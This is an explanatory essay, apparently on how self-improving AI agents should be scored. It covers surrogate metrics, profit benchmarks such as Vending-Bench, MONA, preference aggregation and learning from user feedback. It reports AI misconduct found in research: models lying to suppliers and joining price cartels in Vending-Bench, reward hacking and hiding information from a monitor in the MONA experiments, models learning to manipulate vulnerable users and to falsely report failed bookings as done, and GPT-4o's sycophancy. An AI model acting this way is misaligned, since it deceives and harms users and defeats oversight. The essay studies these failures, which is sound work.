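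The direct way to validate an index is to wait for the real outcome and compare. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with 18 months of revenue. After the first month, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from effects on the revenue that later came in. Choosing whom to target by one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing practice. A policy based on the index performed about as well as one based on the true 18-month figures, although Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had low statistical power.

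### What online platforms have learned

The broadest evidence on whether early results hold up comes from a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues held with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that in 200 Netflix experiments, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. It concludes that running more, shorter tests is worth the loss of reliability, under assumptions it describes as reasonable. But two months is not very long, and a short test can lead to the same launch decision as a longer one while giving a badly wrong estimate of the effect's size.

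The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, such as retention so far. Elaborate indices were hard to explain, and managers stopped trusting a number when nobody could tell them why it had changed. Simple surrogates do worse when the outcome is a rare event, such as booking a holiday, or when a company can raise revenue now by annoying its users.

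The known reversals mostly concern the quality of what users see, which is also what a support agent's updates change:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking, including one against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
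| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent above the comparison group after a year |

A loop that accepted updates on the early figures would have kept the first change and rejected the other two.

More often, the long-term effect has the same sign as the short-term effect but a different size. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges first raised daily active users by 7%, but the gain later settled at 2.5%. Advertising effects tend to grow over time. Pandora, a music-streaming service, varied the number of adverts that listeners heard over 21 months, and the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Various methods that used ordinary records instead of the experiment gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

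Google's researchers found in their advertising experiments that the effect of users learning to notice or ignore adverts rises steeply at first and then levels off, roughly along an exponential curve. A company that knows the shape of the curve can estimate the final effect from early results. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes around a month to reach half its final size. If that effect follows Google's curve, a test would show about 15% of it after one week and 28% after two, so a team could multiply the two-week figure by 3.6. The same correction would be wrong for the Pinterest badges, whose effect shrank.

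What the workshop reported about reversals is less reassuring for a self-improving system. Long experiments take a lot of resources, so platforms reserve them for important changes, and they stop obviously bad tests early, which leaves little systematic public evidence. One participant also described how a surrogate can fail once a team aims at it. Activity on day 7 may predict activity on day 60 across past experiments, but stop doing so when the team starts sending notifications every seven days. An improvement loop keeps any change that raises its score, so it will probably find such tricks more often than a product team does.

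The participants preferred to learn surrogates from long experiments, because correlations in old records may not be causal. This requires at least as many experiments as the surrogate index has components. If the support company ran its 38-week tests one after another, an index with four components would take about three years.

Software shows the same gap between early and late measures. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. A loop that scored coding agents by how much code they produced would record a large improvement even if people used the software no more than before. Downloads also depend on how much new software people want, so the lack of a corresponding rise doesn't show that the extra code was bad.

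### Agents judged on profit

Simulation shortens the wait, because an agent can run a simulated business for a year in far less than a year of real time. The best-known test of this kind began with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which a language model ran a simulated vending machine. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. It then sent an emergency email about the fees it was still being charged. The final balance of such a run doesn't show where it went wrong.

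Its successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for one year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go bankrupt, and customers ask for refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to its instructions, the agent will be "judged solely on [its] bank account balance" at the end.

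The results below come mainly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct occurred in a separate "arena" version of the benchmark, where several models run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods without paying; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
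| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American antitrust law but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six arena games.

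The balance doesn't measure any of this, so a loop that selected on it would keep an update that made the agent lie whenever lying raised the balance. The top scorer never lied, so the table doesn't show that dishonesty is necessary. The selection problem is clearer with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception like that of its recent predecessors, though the model still joined some cartels, and it earned much less than earlier Opus models. Some of the shortfall came from falling for scam suppliers, which is unrelated to honesty. Selecting on profit would have discarded the model's better conduct along with its poor judgement.

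The scores are also noisy, since each is an average of only five or six runs. The leaderboard gives Opus 5 a margin of $2,094 either way, so its lead over Grok 4.7 could be luck. A high rank also doesn't mean that a model runs the business well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result. In *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark in which an agent manages a network of machines and pays for every restocking visit, four of the five models did worse than a simple rule-based system for controlling stock.

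A simulation can also stop resembling real business once the agent recognises that it is a simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, Claude Fable 5.2 knew that it was in a test and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it came 12th. The report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the small orders. Either way, the model's balance is poor evidence of how it would run a real shop.

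Running a real shop avoids that problem but brings back the delay and the cost. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money because mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which of these changes helped. This is the credit assignment problem at the level of whole updates.

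In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* put one agent in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business with purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Real sales accumulate slowly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* reports total sales of just over $14,000 across seven machines, which is too little to compare many versions of an agent.

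### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

A more radical response is to stop training on late outcomes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) raises a different concern about long-term reward, which is that it can teach an agent plans that no person understands. The paper calls the dangerous cases *multi-step reward hacking*, where the agent must combine at least two steps to get the undeserved reward.

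MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the discounted return, MONA counts only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule, but must give the estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, as long as the overseer can see why the preparation helps.

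Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, each with a known way to cheat. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct but ignored how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and code that passed them but failed better, hidden tests. With MONA, the test-writing step was not rewarded for the code's later success, so training did not push the model toward easy tests. Its code scored lower on its own tests than under ordinary training, but higher on the hidden ones.

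In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject it. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing identical finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy collapsed. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without that information, and the swap made no difference.

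The monitor's penalty made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed it, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a block going in, so an agent that first obstructed the camera with a block could score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers also varied the quality of the overseer's estimates. With accurate estimates, the short-sighted agent did the task properly. With very noisy ones, it had to look a few steps ahead to succeed, but there was still a range of planning distances at which it succeeded without cheating.

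These demonstrations are small. The language-model tasks had two steps each, and the researchers told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The results show that long-term reward can cause this kind of cheating and that MONA can remove it, but they don't show how well MONA works over hundreds of steps, where credit assignment is hardest.

MONA also lowers performance, almost by definition, because the agent gives up rewards that ordinary training would have found. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go-playing system AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. The researchers consider more monitoring a better choice for current systems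 and offer MONA for future ones whose plans people can't follow.

MONA does not address single-step cheating. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also still has an incentive to make an action look good to the overseer. Ngo (2020), in *Arguments against myopic training*, had already questioned the whole approach, warning that a model may learn to pursue longer-term goals even when its training is short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step cheating but does not guarantee that it won't happen.

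Other researchers do the opposite and show raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they score it, to discourage flattery. Without seeing the consequences, raters may approve bad advice because it sounds good, but seeing them may lead raters to reward a result that the agent obtained by cheating. The disagreement is about which mistake is worse. MONA also needs overseers who can forecast, and the AI judges in SoundnessBench were poor at that.

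Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval again depends on consequences. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of a model finish each application and used its result as the approval score. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned.

The support company therefore can't use the login index as MONA's approval, because logins are a consequence of what the agent did. Suppose the agent learns to steer customers towards annual contracts in one conversation and to make cancelling difficult in a later one. Retention rises, and logins may rise too as people keep trying to cancel. A supervisor who scores each step by whether it seems likely to help the customer would not reward the combination. The company can still compare retention between versions once or twice a year if it keeps those figures out of the agent's training.

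## Standards that depend on the user

A retention figure averages over all customers, so it can rise while some of them get worse service. A user-relative standard scores each reply by how good it was for the person who received it, so the support company has to decide which facts about that person to use in the scoring.

### Four things a system can serve

Suppose a customer asks the support agent to cancel her plan. The agent offers her three months at half price, she accepts, and she rates the conversation five out of five. Six months later she notices she is paying full price for a service she never uses, and wishes the agent had just cancelled the plan.

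She *asked for* a cancellation, *chose* the discount and *reported liking* the conversation, but *on reflection she endorses* the cancellation she didn't get. An improvement loop that learned from her choice or her rating would make the same offer more often. So would one that learned from 90-day retention, because the discount kept her just long enough to count as retained.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research that helps explain such gaps. People act on momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are and general values, and these can conflict. Their preferences also depend on how they are asked. Preferences between the same options vary with whether people choose, rate or price them, and people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the matching death rate. The company therefore can't assume that a better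 questionnaire would uncover one fixed preference.

### What each signal records

No signal records reflection directly, unless the company goes back and asks. The usual ones are closer to requests, choices or reported liking, and each has a likely bias:

| Signal | Closest to | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: the user picks one of two replies | Choice | Records which reply won but not by how much, often before the user has tried either |
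| Rating | Reported liking | Few people rate, and they differ from those who don't |
| Edit: the user corrects a draft | Request | People leave faults they don't notice or can't be bothered to fix |
| Acceptance: the user takes a suggestion as it stands | Choice | Haste and default settings look like approval |
| Return visit | Choice | Habit, contracts and unsolved problems also bring people back |

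The bias in ratings can be large. Suppose 80% of the company's customers are satisfied, but only 2% of satisfied customers leave a rating, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. Out of 2,000 conversations in a week, 1,600 satisfied customers leave 32 positive ratings and 400 dissatisfied customers leave 40 negative ones, so only 44% of the ratings are positive.

That would not matter much for comparing versions if the response rates stayed fixed. An update that raised satisfaction to 90% would raise the share of positive ratings to 64%. But if another update ended difficult conversations before the rating form appeared, so that only 5% of dissatisfied customers left a rating, the share would rise to 62% without any increase in satisfaction. The company can detect this by surveying a random sample of customers and following up until most have answered. If it knows the response rates, it can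 also reweight the ratings. In the original example, each positive rating represents 50 customers and each negative one represents 10.

Users also say what they want during the conversation. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) separates users' behaviour from the corrections they type. Training on behaviour mainly improved the agent's recommendations, while training on corrections mainly improved how well it handled users' concerns. The two together therefore provide more information than either alone.

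### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons avoid one problem with ratings, which is that one person's four stars may be another's five. To turn them into scores, most developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each reply a a score u(a), and sets the chance that people prefer a to b at

P(a preferred to b) = eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵘ⁽ᵇ⁾)

The chance that a person chooses one reply over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To train a reward model, developers have a neural network produce the scores and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

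If 73 out of 100 people prefer reply a to reply b, the fitted model scores a one point higher. The model treats the other 27 choices as noise, as if everyone had the same taste and sometimes chose by mistake. But those 27 people may belong to a group that would choose b every time, and the pooled data would look the same in both cases.

### What pooling hides

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what happens when a model learns from people who disagree. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the model's input, such as who is judging. The paper proves that if the data sample every pair of options equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

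Suppose the support company tests three styles of reply: a short answer (A), full instructions (B) and a link to a guide (C). Sixty percent of its customers have simple questions and rank the styles A, B, C. The other 40% have complicated problems and rank the styles B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, full instructions | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
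| C, link to a guide | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model ranks B first, although most customers prefer A to either alternative. C is nobody's favourite, but if the company drops it from the test, A comes first. The candidates in an improvement loop change every round, so the order of two versions may depend on which third version happens to be in the data.

B could still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, but that depends on how strongly each group feels, which comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Pooled feedback therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly. Siththaranjan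 and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons, no matter how many there are.

Pooling does less harm when the differences are random. If hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every option, the model's ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit. The larger problem is groups that differ systematically, which also have a reason to lie about their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the link over the full instructions, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

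### Models of disagreement and models of one person

A *distributional* reward model keeps the disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each response instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two responses and others had picked the less harmful one. The models' training data did not show which question each rater had answered, but their predictions still reflected the conflict. In one version, the text of the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture.

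They then gave the models prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model that judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores preferred it 13% of the time, and was only two points less accurate on ordinary helpfulness. When the same model used the average score instead, it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, which was worse than the ordinary model. The benefit came from combining the range with a cautious rule for using it. Such a rule suits safety, but it could also push a support agent towards bland, inoffensive replies that nobody likes much.

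A *personalised* reward model predicts what a particular user would prefer. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to use one. A developer can train a separate system or just a small add-on for each user, or use the reward model to steer a shared system as it writes. Another option is best-of-n selection, in which the shared system writes several replies and the user's reward model chooses among them.

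The difficulty is predicting what a user prefers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions, each with criteria for what its asker wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the criteria on a five-point scale, and the averages were about 4.9 for the first set and 1.5 for the second. Reward models then had to pick the answer that suited the asker, and random guessing would be right half the time.

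Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 72% to 76% in the three subject areas. Five smaller models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task scored 49% to 68%. One of them used SynthesizeMe, a personalisation method from 2025, and scored 58% to 62%.

These results show that a good general judge is a poor substitute for knowing the user, but they don't show that personalisation fails. In the main comparison, the standard reward models weren't given the asker's history, so they could only succeed where personal criteria overlapped with what most people want. Ma and colleagues found that simply adding the history to a standard reward model's input made its judgments worse. The dataset also has only one question per person, while some of the personalised methods were designed to learn from several. Annotators rated the unsuitable answers somewhat lower for general quality, by up to 0.7 points, which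 may have helped the models identify them.

The support company has even less data on each customer. If a customer writes four times a year and rates 3.6% of conversations, as in the earlier example, the company gets about one rating from that customer every seven years. It would learn more by grouping customers by type of problem, or by asking them whether they want a short answer or full instructions.

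### When approval becomes the reward

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training on approval from live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot, partly because it predicted return visits. New users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the rate of giving a thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds.

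People give hearts to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, using a million examples with the share of positive examples set to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. In all three, the rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

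| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye, in one case repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

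The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Even if giving hearts caused people to stay, the first-day figures imply that this gain would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues suggest that developers could block any new model that scores badly on predicted hearts, provided they also check helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The 0.95 correlation supports this only for models that were not trained on the score. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

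The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things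 changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users had responded well. The trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had used to train the update.

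OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to add an optional early-testing phase. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people tire of, but it would help less if the flattery changes what they want.

### Learning which users to exploit

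The Meta and OpenAI cases involved a change in tone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested for worse behavior, namely manipulation and deception. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Each round of training made highly rated conversations more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

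The simulated users gave high ratings to harmful or false responses. In one setting, they wanted encouragement for harmful habits. In another, they wanted to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, and to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users exploitable. These users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else sensible advice. It also did this when the backgrounds didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so it could pick up other cues.

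The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change in the model's behaviour, and detected no change when only 2% of users were exploitable.

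People who review a random sample of conversations can miss this too. If 2% of the support company's weekly conversations, or 40, involved such treatment, a team member who read 20 at random would have a two-in-three chance of seeing none of them. Someone who read 100 would still have a 13% chance of seeing none. The company would do better to look specifically at conversations with customers who seem confused or dependent, and to include conversations from training, where the cues the model has learned are sure to appear.

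No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the users to be exploitable. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of such users, but not how common they are among real users. Results were similar with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective. Live cases in 2025 confirmed the milder concern that real users' approval can reward a pleasing manner over useful answers.

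### Preferences that the system changes

So far, each user has had fixed preferences, however hard they are to measure. A system that talks to someone for months may change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by adding a term to the Markov decision process. As well as the state of the world, s, there is the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a affects what both will be at the next step:

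P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can be good under one and bad under another. Somebody has to decide which state of mind's reward function to use.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first and scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further one +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total after three steps is +100, and converting him is the best policy.

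Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences count. Each has a cost:

| Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it allows even more influence |
| Those the person had at the start | Locks in old views |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out helping people to develop further, and some unwanted influence remains |
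| Those of each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May allow little besides doing nothing |
| Those of the present moment, ignoring all later steps | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and acting on it can still change the person |
| All those the person could come to have, with action allowed only if none of them prefers inaction | May allow nothing at all |

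Judging a system by the user's starting preferences can also lead it to influence the user, even though this may seem the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet. If his assistant pushes him to pursue this ambition, he becomes a poet and hates it. A system that went by his original ambition would keep encouraging him anyway.

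Most existing systems follow one of the first two rules, although no one chose it. Recommendation systems add up clicks as they happen, so they use the user's preferences at each moment. Chatbots that learn from ratings at the end of a conversation use something close to the user's final preferences, because users rate the conversation after it has influenced them. The support customer, for example, gave five stars after the agent had talked her into the discount.

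Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't remove every incentive to influence the user. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which a person has two possible states of mind and one action moves them permanently from the first to the second. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead, and judges each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, will take this action if the long-run average reward afterwards is higher than the best available without it. Short-sighted training, as in MONA, removes the incentive for this kind of slow influence. But clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce clickbait but encourage slow changes to users' preferences.

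Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct rule, but they don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People help friends and children whose wishes change, and mostly do it acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence is unavoidable and often good, as in teaching. They object that inaction always passes the last test in the table, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. Their proposal, which they call constructive alignment, lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

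- *Inner coherence*: it should not set people's momentary wants against their longer-term commitments.
- *Reflective endorsement*: people should still approve of what happened when they look back.
- *Bounded influence*: it should not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

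The third limit has the clearest mathematical form. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. Then

Σₜ d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀) ≤ B

where d measures the distance between two states of mind and B is the total change allowed. A second limit applies to the change at each step.

The limits have to be used together. Reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, because a system could satisfy it by changing people until they approved. Bounded influence restricts how much the system can change them. But Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure θ, which distance to use, how large B should be and who picks the baseline. They describe the proposal as a sketch and report no experiments. At present it is more useful as a list of things to monitor than as a reward.

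They also suggest that the requirements should depend on how much influence a system has, so a support agent that talks to a customer for five minutes would have much lighter requirements than a companion chatbot that talks to somebody every evening. For the support agent, the second and fourth limits would cover much of what is needed. The company could ask a sample of customers after six months whether they were glad of what the agent did, and check whether its replies left them with a correct idea of what they were paying.

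### Taking people at their word

A simpler position is that a system should do what people say they want and leave their deeper interests to them. If the agent misreads a customer's stated choice, she can say so, but she may never learn that the agent has acted on a theory of what is good for her. Overruling people also requires somebody to decide what their true interests are, and the table above shows how open to dispute that is.

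The experiment by Williams and colleagues offers some support for this view. When they had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often justified deception the same way. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about motives. It does show that concern for a user's deeper interests can be used to excuse harmful advice and deception, so a company can't take such reasoning as a sign of good behaviour.

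Critics can reply that systems influence stated choices too, as the discount did. The GPT-4o update also came from listening to users, in a sense, but it used their thumbs-up ratings as a reward. A thumbs-up is a reaction to an answer, and rewarding it is different from following an instruction. An agent that did what the support customer asked would have cancelled her plan before mentioning the discount, and would have had no reason to count her five stars as a success.

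Respect for users' choices also has limits that don't depend on doubting their judgment. Zhou and colleagues treat a user's preference as one objective among several, and argue that training should not reinforce a false answer just because someone finds it reassuring. A customer can decide whether to keep her plan, but her wishes don't change what it costs. Choices that harm other people raise a separate question of who has the authority to decide. Zhou and colleagues also count asking for clarification or confirmation as actions a system can take, so it doesn't have to guess when it is unsure what a user wants.

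The hardest case for this position is a person whose statements conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. She stated both choices, so "do what she says" doesn't settle which one to follow. When she made the rule, the assistant could have asked whether she wanted to be able to cancel it immediately or only after a day's wait. If she chose the wait, she might resent it later, but it would still be her own choice.

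## Who sets the objective, and how to combine conflicting standards

A customer can decide whether to keep her own plan, but she can't change the company's refund policy. If she asks for a refund the policy doesn't allow, the support agent will probably get a better rating by giving it to her. Someone has to decide whether the improvement loop should count that refund as good service, and other people besides the customer have a claim to make that decision.

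### Who can set the standard

Six parties commonly influence what an AI system learns to treat as good work. The entries below are based on their usual roles and won't fit every case.

| Party | How it sets the standard | What it knows | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training rewards, published rules of conduct | How the model behaves across many uses | Sales and a reputation for safety |
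| Deploying firm | Instructions, tool permissions, the acceptance gate | Its products, policies and costs | Lower costs, customers who stay |
| User | Requests, corrections, ratings | Her own situation and wishes | Good service, sometimes at other people's expense |
| Paid rater | Comparisons and labels for training | The rating guidelines and the text on the screen | Wages, whatever happens to the user later |
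| Affected third party | Complaints, lawsuits | Harm that nobody in the conversation sees | Protection |
| Public authority | Laws, inspections, fines | Legal standards, complaints about many firms | Public safety and public support |

Third parties usually have the least influence over the objective. Suppose a customer asks the support agent for the delivery address on an order that her former partner placed through a shared account. She would give the agent five stars for telling her, and the partner would never see the conversation. Zhou and colleagues include requests involving another person's data among the cases where the present user's preferences are not enough.

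Paid raters have more influence than their position suggests, because their choices can become the reward. If one rater prefers a reply because it is polite and another prefers it because it follows the refund policy, both record the same label. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that raters also record why they preferred an answer, whether it broke a constraint and whether it affected anyone besides the user. This takes raters more time, but it lets a developer distinguish careless ratings from disagreements about what matters.

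The person who knows most about a question may have no right to decide it. A customer knows best what would please her, but a regulator's rules override her preferences even if the regulator knows nothing about billing tickets. A company therefore has to state who decides which questions, and whose decision prevails when two decisions conflict.

### Two published specifications

OpenAI publishes an order of precedence for conflicting instructions in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It released a revised version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

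The Spec calls its order of precedence the *chain of command*. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A "developer" here is a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models, such as the support company. That company could forbid refunds above $50, and no customer could persuade the agent to exceed that limit.

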